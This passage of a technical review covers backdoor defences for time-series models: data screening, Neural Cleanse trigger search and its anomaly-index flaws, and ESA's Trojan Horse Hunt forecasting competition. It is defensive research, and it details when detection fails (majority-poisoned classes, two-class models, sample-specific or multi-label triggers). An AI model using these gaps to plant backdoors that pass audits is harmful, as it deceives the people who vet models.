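Neither of the papers that introduced these methods tested a time-series classifier. Tran and colleagues tested spectral signatures only on images, and Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on images and text. Other researchers may have tested the methods on ECG, EEG, activity, radio or speech data, and their results would be stronger evidence than the reasoning that follows.

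In principle, both methods should work on time-series classifiers. A heartbeat classifier has labels to group by, and the network should learn a strong internal feature for a fixed waveform that always appears with the label "normal", as it does for a sticker in images. Both methods can probably handle mixed classes too. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class, which resembles an "abnormal" class that pools several kinds of arrhythmia, and spectral signatures still removed nearly all the poison. TSBA is a harder case because it generates a trigger for each sample, and these triggers may not shift the network's internal representation of every series in the same direction.

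The amount of poison is a less obvious problem. In the paper by Tran and colleagues, 10% means 500 images added to one class, or about 1% of CIFAR-10. In the 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, the attacker altered 10% of the whole training set and gave every altered series the same label. With ten equally common spoken digits, the target class would contain clean series amounting to 9% of the dataset and poisoned series amounting to 10%, so more than half the class would be poisoned. With two equally common classes, only 18% of the target class would be poisoned.

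Both methods, as originally described, fail when most of a class is poisoned. Activation clustering's size rule would discard the clean cluster. Spectral signatures would remove 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples from every class, which is more examples than any of the nine other digit classes contains. Retraining without each cluster in turn might still work, because it doesn't rely on the poison being a minority.

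Small datasets are also difficult because a class may have fewer series than the network has hidden features. The last hidden layer of a standard ResNet-34 has 512 features, but 100 series span at most 99 dimensions after centring. The direction of greatest variation therefore depends partly on which series happen to be in the sample, and a single odd recording can determine it.

Tran and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee requires $n$ to be on the order of $d\log n/\varepsilon$. If the unspecified constant is 1, then 512 features and 10% poison require about 56,000 examples per class. That figure is too pessimistic to use as a rule, because the method worked with 5,250 examples in their own CIFAR-10 experiments at 5% poison, where the same formula gives about 12,000 even counting only one feature for each of the layer's 64 filters.

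Random matrix theory gives a better idea of the cost. If noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the top singular vector reveals something about the poison only when

$$\|\Delta\|^2>\frac{\sigma^2\sqrt{d/n}}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With 512 features and 10% poison, spectral signatures need the clean and poisoned means to be about 1.9$\sigma$ apart in a class of 5,000 and 5.0$\sigma$ apart in a class of 100. The extra separation needed in the small class is probably less in practice, because a trained classifier's features tend to vary along far fewer than 512 directions. Activation clustering may work better because it first reduces each example to 10 numbers, although it has to estimate those 10 components from the same 100 series.

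One relevant observation from inside time-series classifiers comes from *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Dong and colleagues planted backdoors in trained models without using the original training data, then compared each filter's response norm (the overall strength of its output) on triggered and clean series. The norms differed clearly when the attack had succeeded, above all in the late layers, but hardly at all when it had failed. Dong and colleagues therefore rank examples by their response in the late layers, isolate the top 5%, and make the model unlearn them. They found that isolating 5% was enough when 10% of the examples were poisoned.

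This supports the idea that a trigger leaves a trace in late layers, but the published comparison covers only one network, InceptionTime, on one dataset, Coffee. That dataset contains 56 spectra of coffee beans, which researchers treat as time series. Response strength is also a cruder signal than the direction that spectral signatures use. When Tran and colleagues measured the length of the feature vector on CIFAR-10, clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially. On heartbeats, ranking by strength might also pick out harmless recordings with a large amplitude.

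### Forecasting has no classes to group by

Both methods need labels to determine which examples to compare. Forecasting windows have none, so Nguyen and colleagues used clusters as labels when they tested spectral signatures. They ran k-means on each window's features from the layer before the output to sort the windows into 5, 10 or 20 clusters, then scored the windows within each cluster.

These invented labels can't replace real ones. An image with a false label stands out because the attacker has put it among images of a different kind. K-means groups windows by similarity, so it tends to remove that contrast. If the trigger barely affects the features, a poisoned window is grouped with the clean windows it resembles. If the trigger affects them strongly, the poisoned windows may form their own cluster, leaving few clean windows to compare them with.

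Clean data also varies widely. A forecaster has to represent traffic at three in the morning very differently from traffic at rush hour. Within a broad cluster, the direction of greatest variation could easily be the time of day or the level of congestion. Removing the highest-scoring samples would then discard rare traffic jams, which are especially important for training a forecaster.

Nguyen and colleagues adapted two newer screening methods, TED and TED++, in the same way. At each layer of the network, TED finds the example's nearest neighbour from its predicted class and records how that neighbour ranks among all neighbours. A clean example should stay close to its class at every layer, while a poisoned one may start among examples of its original class and move to the target class in later layers. TED therefore looks for unusual sequences of ranks. TED++ also models the region that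 each class occupies at each layer, and gives the worst possible rank to any example outside its predicted class's region.

Sliding windows may undermine this idea even with good labels. Two neighbouring 24-step windows share 23 steps, so the nearest neighbour of almost any window, poisoned or clean, is likely to be the same stretch of the record shifted by one step. Both kinds of window could therefore have unremarkable ranks.

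Nguyen and colleagues left activation clustering and other class-based methods out of their comparison. Spectral signatures also works class by class, and they gave it k-means labels. They could have done the same for activation clustering but didn't, so their study provides no evidence about activation clustering in forecasting.

### One injection, dozens of windows

A screening method also needs a clear idea of what to remove. Take windows with 12 steps of history and 12 of future, and an attacker who writes a trigger of $L_{\text{tgr}}$ steps followed immediately by a target pattern of $L_{\text{ptn}}$ steps, neither longer than 12. A window of 24 steps can overlap this block in

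$$24+L_{\text{tgr}}+L_{\text{ptn}}-1$$

positions. Of these windows, $13-L_{\text{tgr}}$ have the whole trigger in their history, and exactly one has the whole trigger in its history and the whole pattern in its future. The four-step trigger and six-step pattern used as an example earlier give 33, 9 and 1. Every extra step in either part brings in one more window.

The defender has to choose $\varepsilon$ without knowing which windows should count as poisoned. If the attacker injects at 3% of the time steps, 3% of windows contain the complete trigger and pattern in the right places, about a quarter have a complete trigger in their history, and well over half contain at least one altered step. Removing 1.5 times the poisoned share would discard 4.5% of the data under the first definition, more than a third under the second, and all or nearly all of it under the third.

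The narrow definition is unsafe. In the window one step later, the history contains the trigger and the first step of the pattern, and the future contains the rest. A forecaster trained on that window still learns that the false surge continues after the trigger. Even if a defender removed every perfectly aligned window, the forecaster would learn most of the backdoor from the others.

### Results on three forecasting datasets

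The table shows FDER averaged over three forecasters. A score of 0.5 means no net gain.

| Dataset | Attack | Spectral signatures | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | Random | 0.502 | 0.528 | 0.499 |
| PEMS03 | FreqBack | 0.475 | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| PEMS03 | BackTime | 0.539 | 0.495 | 0.513 |
| Weather | Random | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.644 |
| Weather | FreqBack | 0.492 | 0.501 | 0.585 |
| Weather | BackTime | 0.488 | 0.539 | 0.498 |
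| ETTm1 | Random | 0.505 | 0.527 | 0.516 |
| ETTm1 | FreqBack | 0.552 | 0.526 | 0.536 |
| ETTm1 | BackTime | 0.534 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Most of these scores are close to those of an unprotected model, even though Nguyen and colleagues kept the best of the three cluster counts for spectral signatures. The best PEMS03 result, 0.539 for spectral signatures against BackTime, comes almost entirely from one forecaster, SimpleTM. SimpleTM scored 0.663 because its MAE_P rose from 9.131 to 13.971 while its MAE_C rose only from 17.268 to 17.621. FEDformer scored 0.509. TimesNet scored 0.444 and got worse on both measures, as MAE_C rose from 19.459 to 21.891 and MAE_P fell from 22.713 to 20.544.

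The Weather results against the Random attack are an exception to the general failure. Spectral signatures scored between 0.617 and 0.640 on all three forecasters, with no loss of clean accuracy on average. TED++ did much better on FEDformer, scoring 0.845, with MAE_P rising from 13.400 to 45.224 and MAE_C only from 9.282 to 9.412. But it scored 0.514 on SimpleTM, and its gain on TimesNet was the "false win" described earlier.

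The Random attack uses the same trigger every time, so it should push poisoned windows in a consistent direction. BackTime varies its trigger, and on Weather none of the three methods scored above 0.54 against it. This resembles the results on images, where screening works best against a fixed, visible mark. But a fixed trigger alone can't explain successful detection, because all three methods failed against the Random attack on PEMS03.

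### How much does dilution explain?

According to Nguyen and colleagues, screening fails mainly because the attacker poisons only 30% of the channels, so the signal is diluted when the defender scores whole windows.

A toy case shows the size of the effect. Suppose each of $C$ channels contributes one number with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and poisoning raises that number by $\delta$ in a share $p$ of the channels. The defender adds the numbers up. The separation between poisoned and clean windows, in standard deviations of the total, is

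$$s_{\text{poisoned channels}}=\frac{pC\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{pC}}=\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{pC},\qquad s_{\text{all channels}}=\frac{pC\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{C}}=\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\,p\sqrt{C}$$

If a fraction $p$ of the channels is poisoned, a whole-window score has $\sqrt p$ times the separation of a score limited to the poisoned channels. With 30% of channels poisoned, that is $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 55%.

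Detection can still beat chance after losing 45% of the separation, because PEMS03 has 358 channels and even a small shift in each poisoned one adds up. If noise is independent across channels and $\delta$ is half of $\sigma$, the whole-window score separates the groups by 2.8 standard deviations. Independent noise describes traffic poorly, though, because sensors across a city rise and fall together, and adding them up doesn't cancel that shared movement. The table repeats the calculation with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of channels, a value chosen only for illustration. The AUROC values assume normally distributed scores.

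| Noise | 107 poisoned channels only | All 358 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.2 (AUROC above 0.99) | 2.8 (AUROC 0.98) |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 0.90 (AUROC 0.74) | 0.27 (AUROC 0.58) |

With correlated noise, the whole-window score keeps only about 30% of the separation and is barely better than guessing. The score limited to the poisoned channels also becomes mediocre. Much of the loss comes from the channels moving together, and dilution further weakens an already weak signal.

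The Weather results also count against dilution as the only cause. All three methods did better against the Random attack on Weather than on PEMS03, although the attacker poisons almost the same share of channels (six of 21 on Weather). If dilution were the only cause, the relative loss should be similar on both datasets, and with independent noise, Weather's smaller number of channels should make detection harder.

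Nguyen and colleagues found direct evidence that the signal differs between channels. They measured how closely each window in the Weather data resembles its nearest neighbours, one channel at a time, giving most weight to the steps around the start of the forecast. Under BackTime, poisoned windows were unusually close to their neighbours in the poisoned channels, as expected when an attacker reuses a target pattern, but not in the clean channels. TimeGuard uses this difference by selecting training data separately for each channel, and it loses its advantage when it selects whole windows instead.

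That measurement shows that scoring the series themselves channel by channel can find poison. Spectral signatures, TED and TED++ might still fail with a channel-by-channel score, because they use hidden features, in which a forecaster may already have mixed the channels.

Poisoning every channel would remove the dilution and leave the other obstacles in place. Nguyen and colleagues did this on PEMS03 with BackTime, but tested only PDB and TimeGuard. Running spectral signatures on the same data would test whether dilution is the main obstacle. If it is, the method's score should rise well above 0.54. If the score stays there, the missing classes and overlapping windows are more likely to be the cause.

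## Reverse-engineering the trigger of a sequence classifier

Someone who downloads a trained classifier has no training data to screen, but can still search the model for a pattern that makes it assign every input the same label. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) proposed the best-known search of this kind in *Neural Cleanse* and tested it on models that recognise digits, traffic signs and faces.

### Searching for a shortcut

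A trigger acts as a shortcut between classes. To make a clean heartbeat classifier label every beat "normal", one has to change the beats a great deal, because an arrhythmic beat must lose whatever makes it look arrhythmic. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger is enough. If $\delta_y$ is the smallest change that sends inputs from all other classes to label $y$, and $y'$ is the attacker's label, then

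$$\delta_{y'}\le|\text{trigger}|\ll\min_{y\ne y'}\delta_y$$

The first inequality holds whenever one trigger works on every input. The second depends on the assumptions that the attacker kept the trigger small to avoid notice and that no other label can be reached with an equally small change to the inputs.

Neural Cleanse estimates $\delta_y$ with a mask $m$, which determines where to change the input, and a pattern $\Delta$, which determines what to write there. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and colour $k$,

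$$x'_{i,j,k}=(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,k}+m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,k}$$

A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel, 0 leaves it alone, and anything between blends the two. A series has one time index instead of two coordinates, and channels instead of colours, so the search for label $y$ becomes

$$x'_{t,c}=(1-m_t)\,x_{t,c}+m_t\,\Delta_{t,c},\qquad \min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t$$

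The first term is large when the classifier does not label altered inputs as $y$, and the second grows with the mask. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) explain in *BEAGLE* that $\lambda$ starts small, so that the search first finds a pattern that works on most inputs, and then rises to shrink the mask. The defender repeats the search for every label to get one mask size per label.

In an image, one mask value covers all three colours of a pixel, which suits a trigger such as a sticker. If one value likewise covers every channel at a time step, the search has to overwrite all the channels at that step even when the trigger is in only one. A separate mask value for each reading avoids this but adds unknowns. KickvsPunch, one of the datasets in the 2022 experiments by Jiang and colleagues, has 62 channels and up to 841 steps, so its mask would have 52,142 values. Because the whole dataset contains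 only 26 series, the search can probably find a small pattern that produces any given label, whether or not anyone planted a trigger.

### Scoring the masks

The defender then has to decide whether the smallest mask is abnormally small. If $L$ stands for the list of mask sizes, the anomaly index is

$$\text{AI}=\frac{|\min(L)-\text{med}(L)|}{1.4826\cdot\text{med}\big(|L-\text{med}(L)|\big)}$$

The median in the denominator is the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that one extreme value barely affects. The factor 1.4826 scales the MAD to match the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor, and the label with the smallest mask is the suspected target.

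Suppose a defender checks a classifier of ten spoken digits, with recordings of 93 steps, and finds these (invented) mask sizes:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 41 | 38 | 45 | 36 | 43 | 9 | 40 | 47 | 34 | 42 |
| Distance from the median | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 31.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The median size is 40.5 and the median distance is 3.5, so

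$$\text{AI}=\frac{31.5}{1.4826\times 3.5}=6.07$$

and the defender should suspect digit 5. If the smallest working mask for that digit had covered 31 steps instead of nine, the index would have been 1.83 and the model would have passed.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, write that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to contain a backdoor. An index above 2 doesn't establish that probability. If ten clean mask sizes were independent draws from a normal distribution, each would have a 2.3% chance of falling at least two standard deviations below the mean, and at least one would do so in about 21% of clean models. The false-alarm rate for real mask sizes may be higher or lower, and the only way to learn it is to score clean models too. Some of the clean traffic-sign models that Qiu and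 colleagues scored had an index above 2.

### Why two classes always give 0.67

Take a classifier with two labels and mask sizes $t_1<t_2$. The median is $(t_1+t_2)/2$, and both sizes lie the same distance from it, $d=(t_2-t_1)/2$. The MAD is therefore also $d$, and

$$\text{AI}=\frac{d}{1.4826\,d}=\frac{1}{1.4826}\approx 0.67$$

The mask sizes cancel out, so the index would be 0.67 even if one mask covered two steps and the other 200. The standard test therefore passes every two-class model as clean. Qiu and colleagues published this proof for images, but it does not depend on the kind of input.

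The value 0.67 is also the index's minimum for any number of classes. More than half of the masks are always at least as close to the median as the smallest mask is, so the MAD can't exceed the smallest mask's distance from the median, which is the numerator of the index.

Three or four classes are not much better. With three masks of sizes $a<b<c$, the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps, $b-a$ and $c-b$. Sizes of 9, 30 and 52 give an index of 0.67 despite one very small mask, while 30, 40 and 42 give 3.37. For three independent normal draws, the index would exceed 2 about 23% of the time. With four classes, it exceeds 2 only if the smallest mask is more than 1.48 times as far from the median as the largest, so one unusually large mask can hide the backdoor.

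Datasets with so few classes are common in research on time-series backdoors. Eight of the 13 datasets that Jiang and colleagues used in 2022 have two classes, including one of their two heartbeat datasets. Of the eight datasets that Huang and colleagues used, one has two classes, three have three and two have four. The two studies share two datasets. Of the 19 different datasets they used in total, nine have two classes and only five have more than four.

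A defender with a two-class model can still search for a trigger, but needs to compare the result with something other than the second label. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) compares the suspect model with a repaired copy of itself, so the comparison should not depend on the number of labels. The paper tests this method on image models.

### When the trigger isn't a small patch

A trigger that adds a low-amplitude wave to the whole series requires a large mask. Suppose the readings run from 0 to 1 and the trigger raises a reading of 0.5 by 0.1. Even with the pattern at its maximum of 1, the mask must be 0.2 at that step. A mask with values like this across the series is about four times the size of one for a patch that overwrites 5% of the steps.

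Neural Cleanse also fails on images when the trigger covers the whole input. Cheng and colleagues tested it on 20 backdoored and 20 clean image models for each of several attacks, so guessing would be right half the time. It classified 88% of the models correctly when the trigger was a small patch, but only 55% and 45% for two photo filters that recolour the whole picture, and 65% for WaNet, which slightly warps it. The pattern it recovered from one WaNet model was so large that it looked like an ordinary feature of the target class.

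Pixel values have a fixed range, but sensor readings often don't. If nothing limits the pattern, the search can repeatedly halve the mask and double the pattern, so the blend approaches plain addition of a wave while the mask size approaches zero. Every label could then have a tiny mask. The defender must therefore choose a limit for such data, and the mask sizes depend on that choice.

Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on all inputs, so sample-specific triggers cause a different problem, again on both images and time series. TSBA's triggers average only 2.1% of the signal's height, so size is not the obstacle. By the same arithmetic, they would need a mask no larger than the one for a 5% patch.

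An attacker can also backdoor many labels at once. Wang and colleagues assume that most labels are clean, because a backdoored label's small mask is an outlier only if few other labels have one. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes an image attack that can send an input to any class the attacker chooses. The attack evaded Neural Cleanse on every dataset in the paper's tests. The same reasoning applies to a time-series classifier with a trigger for each label.

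If a short waveform triggers the backdoor wherever it appears, it also does so at one fixed position, so a small mask exists there. Reverse-engineering is harder when the trigger has to follow something in the input, such as the peak of each heartbeat, just as a pair of glasses has to follow a face in a photograph. Unequal lengths are a problem more specific to time series. Recordings in ArabicDigits range from 4 to 93 steps, so a mask near step 80 covers only padding in most short ones. Developers can resize photographs to a common shape, but stretching a series changes its frequencies.

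### Tests on heartbeats, gestures and activity data

Jiang et al. and Huang et al. each ran Neural Cleanse on time-series classifiers to test how well their own attack withstands it. Neither group tested it against TimeTrojan.

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of unlearning, the repair step that retrains the model on correctly labeled inputs containing the recovered pattern. The table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate fell across their 13 datasets.

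| Trigger | Smallest to largest drop | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme values at the start of the series | 42.1 to 58.9 | 51.5 |
| Extreme values over the peaks or troughs | 45.1 to 62.0 | 53.1 |
| The same low-amplitude noise along every series | 25.2 to 41.6 | 33.2 |
| TSBA, attacker only poisons the data | 1.4 to 5.4 | 3.1 |
| TSBA, attacker trains the model | 0.2 to 3.0 | 1.5 |

This order fits the method's assumptions. Short triggers were the easiest to remove, and placing them over peaks made no difference, which suggests that the method can handle a moving trigger in practice. The most informative comparison is between the noise trigger and the data-poisoning version of TSBA. Both cover the whole series and were fairly strong before the defense (64% to 81% and 69% to 94%), yet the drops differ by 30 points. Making a trigger sample-specific therefore seems to hinder the search more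 than making it long. The pattern was the same on the heartbeat dataset ECG5000, where the success rate fell by 56.1 points for the fixed trigger and by 5.2 for the data-poisoning TSBA.

These results provide little evidence about detection, though, because Jiang and colleagues report no anomaly indices and no scores for clean models. The standard test can't single out a label on the eight two-class datasets, so they must have chosen which pattern to unlearn another way, perhaps by using the target label they had set.

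The successes are also less impressive than they look. The short triggers worked on only about half of the inputs even before the defense. Jiang and colleagues ran the defense on one architecture, a fully convolutional network, but computed the drops in success rate from undefended results for three others. Relative to one of those, a temporal convolutional network (TCN), the fixed trigger's success rate falls to exactly 0% on five datasets. One of them is Haptics, a five-class dataset on which an unattacked TCN is right only half the time, so at least a few triggered inputs should be misclassified into the attacker's class. Either unlearning trained the model to avoid that class when the trigger is present, or the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Relative to the same TCN results, the noise trigger still succeeds on 28% to 54% of inputs, which contradicts the paper's statement that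 all three simple attacks ended below 10%.

Huang and colleagues tested detection on three datasets: Epilepsy (four activities, recorded with accelerometers), RacketSports (four classes of sport and stroke, recorded with a smartwatch) and UWave (eight gestures). They chose datasets with more than three classes, citing Qiu and colleagues, and so left out their EEG data, which has two. They attacked five architectures on each dataset, with one target label per model.

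One study found triggers in time series hard to recover, so it relaxed the settings. A pattern had to work on only 90% of inputs, and an anomaly index above 0.8 was enough to flag a label. That threshold is just above 0.67, the lowest value a model's largest index can take. If mask sizes in clean models were normally distributed, most clean models with four or eight classes would exceed the threshold by chance.

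| Attack and search | Right label | Wrong label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSBA, standard search | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| FreqBack, standard search | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| FreqBack, search with a frequency term | 10 | 2 | 3 |

The standard search did no better overall than naming a random label for every model, which would give about three right answers out of 15. But it named a label for only 11 of the 30 models and was right for seven of them, when chance would give two or three, so it does detect some trace of the backdoor. It named no label for the other 19 despite the loose threshold, perhaps because it often found no pattern that worked on 90% of inputs.

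### What to make of tests by attackers

People who propose an attack want it to evade defenses, and a defense can fail simply because nobody tuned it for the new data. Huang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by loosening the thresholds and building a stronger version of the search. A bigger limitation is that they ran Neural Cleanse against TSBA and FreqBack, whose triggers vary by sample, but not against their own fixed noise segment, the kind of trigger the method was designed to find. So there is no published detection result for a fixed trigger in time series, which is the easiest case.

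Attack researchers also have little reason to measure false alarms, because an attack evades detection as long as the backdoored model scores below the threshold. Some papers on image attacks do include a clean model for comparison. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports maximum indices of 0.81 and 1.65 for two backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 1.32 for a clean one. The clean model's index falls between the other two, so no threshold could separate it from both backdoored models. Neither group published a clean-model score for time series, so their results don't show how often Neural Cleanse would flag a clean heartbeat classifier.

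The search can raise false alarms because clean models have natural shortcuts. Lukas and Kerschbaum report that it easily settles on a pattern that nobody planted but that pushes most inputs towards one class. In their image experiments, Neural Cleanse often missed backdoors in smaller models, but it recovered the trigger accurately when it did detect one. This may matter for time series, because classifiers trained on a few hundred series also tend to be small.

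### Searching at the frequencies that matter

The frequency term in the last row of the table is the one change to the search that has a published test on time series. Huang and colleagues add a penalty of roughly this form to the search, where $S$ is the model's measured sensitivity to each frequency, $p$ is the recovered trigger and $\mathcal{F}$ converts it to frequencies:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big\|S_{\cdot,c}-\mathcal{F}(p)_{\cdot,c}\big\|_2^2$$

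The penalty steers the search towards patterns at the frequencies the model is most sensitive to. A real defender could compute it, since it requires only the model and clean data.

With this term, the search found the right label on all five UWave models, where a random guess would be right one time in eight, and on four of the five RacketSports models. It found the right label on only one Epilepsy model. The gain may be specific to FreqBack, because that attack shapes its triggers to match the same sensitivity measure. Huang and colleagues did not test the term against TSBA, and they kept the 0.8 threshold.

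Identifying the target label did not usually lead to a repair. In five of the ten models whose target the search had identified, the attack still succeeded on more than 90% of triggered inputs after unlearning. In another, the attack success rate fell to zero, but accuracy on clean gestures dropped from 87.5% to 31.8%. The recovered patterns were apparently similar enough to the real triggers to reveal the target, but not to remove the backdoor through unlearning. Finding a target label might still be enough reason to reject a downloaded classifier, provided that clean models rarely produce the same result.

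## Reverse-engineering the trigger of a forecaster

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each possible label, but a forecaster has no labels. It outputs one number for each channel at each future time step, and an attacker can target any values.

For a model that predicts a single number, such as tomorrow's peak electricity load, a defender could still imitate the classifier search by dividing the values into ten ranges and treating each range as a label. This becomes impossible with many outputs. A forecast of 400 steps on three channels contains 1,200 numbers, so ten ranges for each would give $10^{1200}$ targets.

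Searching for the input change that moves the forecast most doesn't work either, because a forecaster is supposed to react to its input. If traffic readings rise over the last hour, any good model predicts more traffic. So the defender has to assume that a backdoor changes the forecast in some way that ordinary forecasting would not. In 2025, the European Space Agency (ESA) held a public competition built on one such assumption, that the backdoored model copies the trigger into its forecast.

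### Forty-five forecasters for one spacecraft

Spacecraft operators have to retrain their telemetry forecasters regularly because the environment and the mission change, and each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the data. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy et al., 2026) describes an auditor who receives an updated model but may not see its training data, for instance because a subcontractor trained it. Detecting an unfamiliar reaction isn't enough, because a forecaster can also learn one from a harmless new sequence of commands. An engineer has to see the trigger's shape to judge whether somebody planted it.

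The competition, called Trojan Horse Hunt ("trojan" means a backdoor), ran on Kaggle, a data science contest website, from 29 May to 29 August 2025 and drew 217 teams. The teams worked with 14 years of readings from three channels of one mission, averaged to one reading every ten minutes. Every model was an N-HiTS, a forecasting network whose stacked blocks work at different time resolutions. Each model takes 400 steps as input, nearly three days, and predicts the next 400.

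The organisers trained one clean model and fine-tuned 45 copies of it. For each copy they designed a trigger of 75 steps (12.5 hours) in one, two or three channels, and added it at intervals of 400 steps to a stretch of data that made up a thirtieth of the record. That stretch is about 24,500 steps long, enough for 50 to 60 repetitions. Most windows with a trigger in their history then had the next repetition in their future, so the model learned to forecast a copy:

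$$f_p(X)\approx f_c(X),\qquad f_p(X+T)\approx f_c(X)+T$$

Here $f_p$ is the poisoned model, $f_c$ the clean one, $X$ a clean history and $T$ the trigger. Model 37 was a control that the organisers fine-tuned only on clean data. They discarded triggers that produced a weak reaction or none, so the backdoors in the other 44 models all worked well.

### What the contestants knew

The teams received the clean data, the clean model and the code that trained it. They knew that every trigger was 75 steps long, that each model had a single trigger, and that the backdoor copied it. The launch description, *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* by Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2025), also described the trigger as added to the signal rather than replacing it, and showed an example. The teams did not know the triggers' shapes, the delay before the copy appears, or the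 details of the poisoning.

Nguyen and colleagues object that this setting assumes access to clean data and a clean model of the same design. The clean model may have mattered less than it seems. The leading methods that Kotowski and colleagues could document all worked from forecasts, although they had expected some teams to compare the clean model's weights with those of the suspect models. The winner's published formulas need only the suspect model and clean data.

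The contestants also had feedback that no auditor would have. Each team could submit three sets of answers a day and see its score on 15 of the triggers. The ranking was based on the other 30, which limits overfitting, but teams could still use the public score to choose between methods and settings.

### Scoring a reconstruction

The score compares the true trigger $y$ with a team's reconstruction $\hat y$, and lower is better:

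$$\text{NMAE}_{\text{range}}=\text{mean}_i\,\min\big(1,\ |\hat y_i-y_i|/R\big),\qquad R=\max(0,y_1,\dots,y_{225})-\min(0,y_1,\dots,y_{225})$$

The mean covers 225 values (75 steps on three channels). The divisor $R$ is the trigger's range, with an extra zero counted as one of its values. The extra zero keeps $R$ from being 0 when a trigger is constant. Trigger 12, for example, equals −0.05 everywhere, so its $R$ is 0.05, and a team that answered −0.04 throughout would score 0.2. The cap of 1 prevents a few extreme values from dominating the average.

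Answering "no trigger" for every model gives a score of 0.173, which benefits from the many channels that had no trigger. Among the 30 models that decided the ranking, the 29 triggers occupy exactly half of the 90 channels, so the winning score of 0.044 corresponds to an average error of up to 9% of the trigger's range in the channels that had one.

### The baseline, term by term

As a starting point, the organisers adapted the Neural Cleanse search. Their method looks for the candidate trigger $\delta$ that minimises

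$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=-1.5\,|f_p(X+\delta)-f_p(X)|+2\,|(X+\delta)-f_p(X+\delta)|-0.5\,\|\delta\|_2$$

- The first term rewards a candidate for changing the forecast.
- The second penalises any difference between the altered history and the forecast that follows it. It represents the assumption that the backdoor copies the trigger.
- The third rewards large candidates, whereas Neural Cleanse penalises them. Its purpose is to keep the search from settling on an empty trigger.

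The method first adds short spikes to each channel and keeps only the channels where the spikes change the forecast. It then runs the search and smooths the result. It scored 0.150, not much better than answering "no trigger" every time.

The second term probably explains part of this. Suppose the search has found the true trigger and the copy appears at the same position in the forecast as the trigger has in the history. Then

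$$(X+T)-f_p(X+T)\approx(X+T)-(f_c(X)+T)=X-f_c(X)$$

The trigger cancels out, so the penalty is as large as it would be without a trigger. Only the ordinary difference between the last three days and the next three remains. A candidate trigger can reduce this difference by making the history look more like the forecast, which is unrelated to any backdoor.

The other two terms favour large candidates, and the search also takes large steps. With a learning rate of 0.2, the optimizer can change each value by up to about 0.2 per update, while several of the triggers have an amplitude of only 0.05. Kotowski and colleagues had to exclude the baseline's outlying reconstructions from the common scale they used to plot the others. They had warned in the launch description that the method was semi-automatic and too inflexible for practical use.

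Only 34% of the teams beat this baseline, and many of those reused one public notebook that scored 0.098. Fourteen teams did better than the notebook, so the contest produced far fewer independent successes than one might expect from its 217 entries.

### The winning search

Ambros Marzetta, who competed as AmbrosM and later became a co-author of the 2026 paper, won with a score of 0.044. His loss compares the change in the forecast with the candidate itself:

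$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=-\frac{\|f_p(X+\delta)-f_p(X)\|}{\|f_p(X+\delta)-(f_p(X)+\delta)\|^{1.3}+0.0001}$$

The numerator measures how strongly the model reacts, and the denominator measures the copying error, which is how far that reaction is from an exact copy. Subtracting the ordinary forecast $f_p(X)$ removes the problem in the baseline's second term. The copying error can't be used as the loss on its own, because an empty candidate has a copying error of zero. The ratio avoids this because an empty candidate also causes no reaction, so its loss is 0, the worst possible value.

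In a hypothetical example, two candidate triggers each have size 0.3. The model reproduces the first with an error of 0.03, which gives a loss of about −28. The second changes the forecast by only 0.06, and that change doesn't resemble the candidate, so the copying error is about 0.3 and the loss is −0.3. The search therefore strongly favors the candidate that the model copies.

Marzetta used this loss in the first three of five steps:

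1. Try 35 simple shapes, such as lines, steps, waves and square pulses, in different combinations of channels. Insert each at five positions in the history and keep the one with the lowest average loss.
2. Improve it with 16 kinds of small change, including scaling, shifting, tilting, squeezing and smoothing.
3. Refine all the values by gradient descent, inserting the candidate at many random places in the clean data.
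4. Replace the candidate with the model's own reaction to it, and repeat.
5. Set a channel to zero if all its values are below 0.005.

The first step assumes that people who design triggers by hand choose shapes that look simple on a plot. This assumption doesn't help against an attacker who optimises triggers with a neural network, as BackTime does. But the method doesn't depend entirely on guessing shapes. Marzetta's search closely reconstructed trigger 19, a random, rapidly switching signal that the organisers included because nobody could guess it.

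Kotowski and colleagues attribute much of the best teams' accuracy to two of these ideas. All the top submissions selected the affected channels and set the rest to zero, and the best two also tested each candidate at several positions in the history. The second-placed team, ESA Sports, searched differently, evolving 100 random candidates over 50 generations and improving the best fifth of each generation by gradient descent.

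Its score was 0.051. The winner's lead over second place is less certain than the statistical test by Kotowski and colleagues implies. They call the order of the top five indisputable because of that test, which covered 6,750 individual values, but the values came from only 30 triggers, and neighbouring values in a trigger depend on each other.

### Feeding the reaction back in

Step 4 is a fixed-point iteration. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. The relevant function here is the change that a candidate causes in the forecast:

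$$G(\delta)=f_p(X+\delta)-f_p(X),\qquad \delta_{k+1}=G(\delta_k)$$

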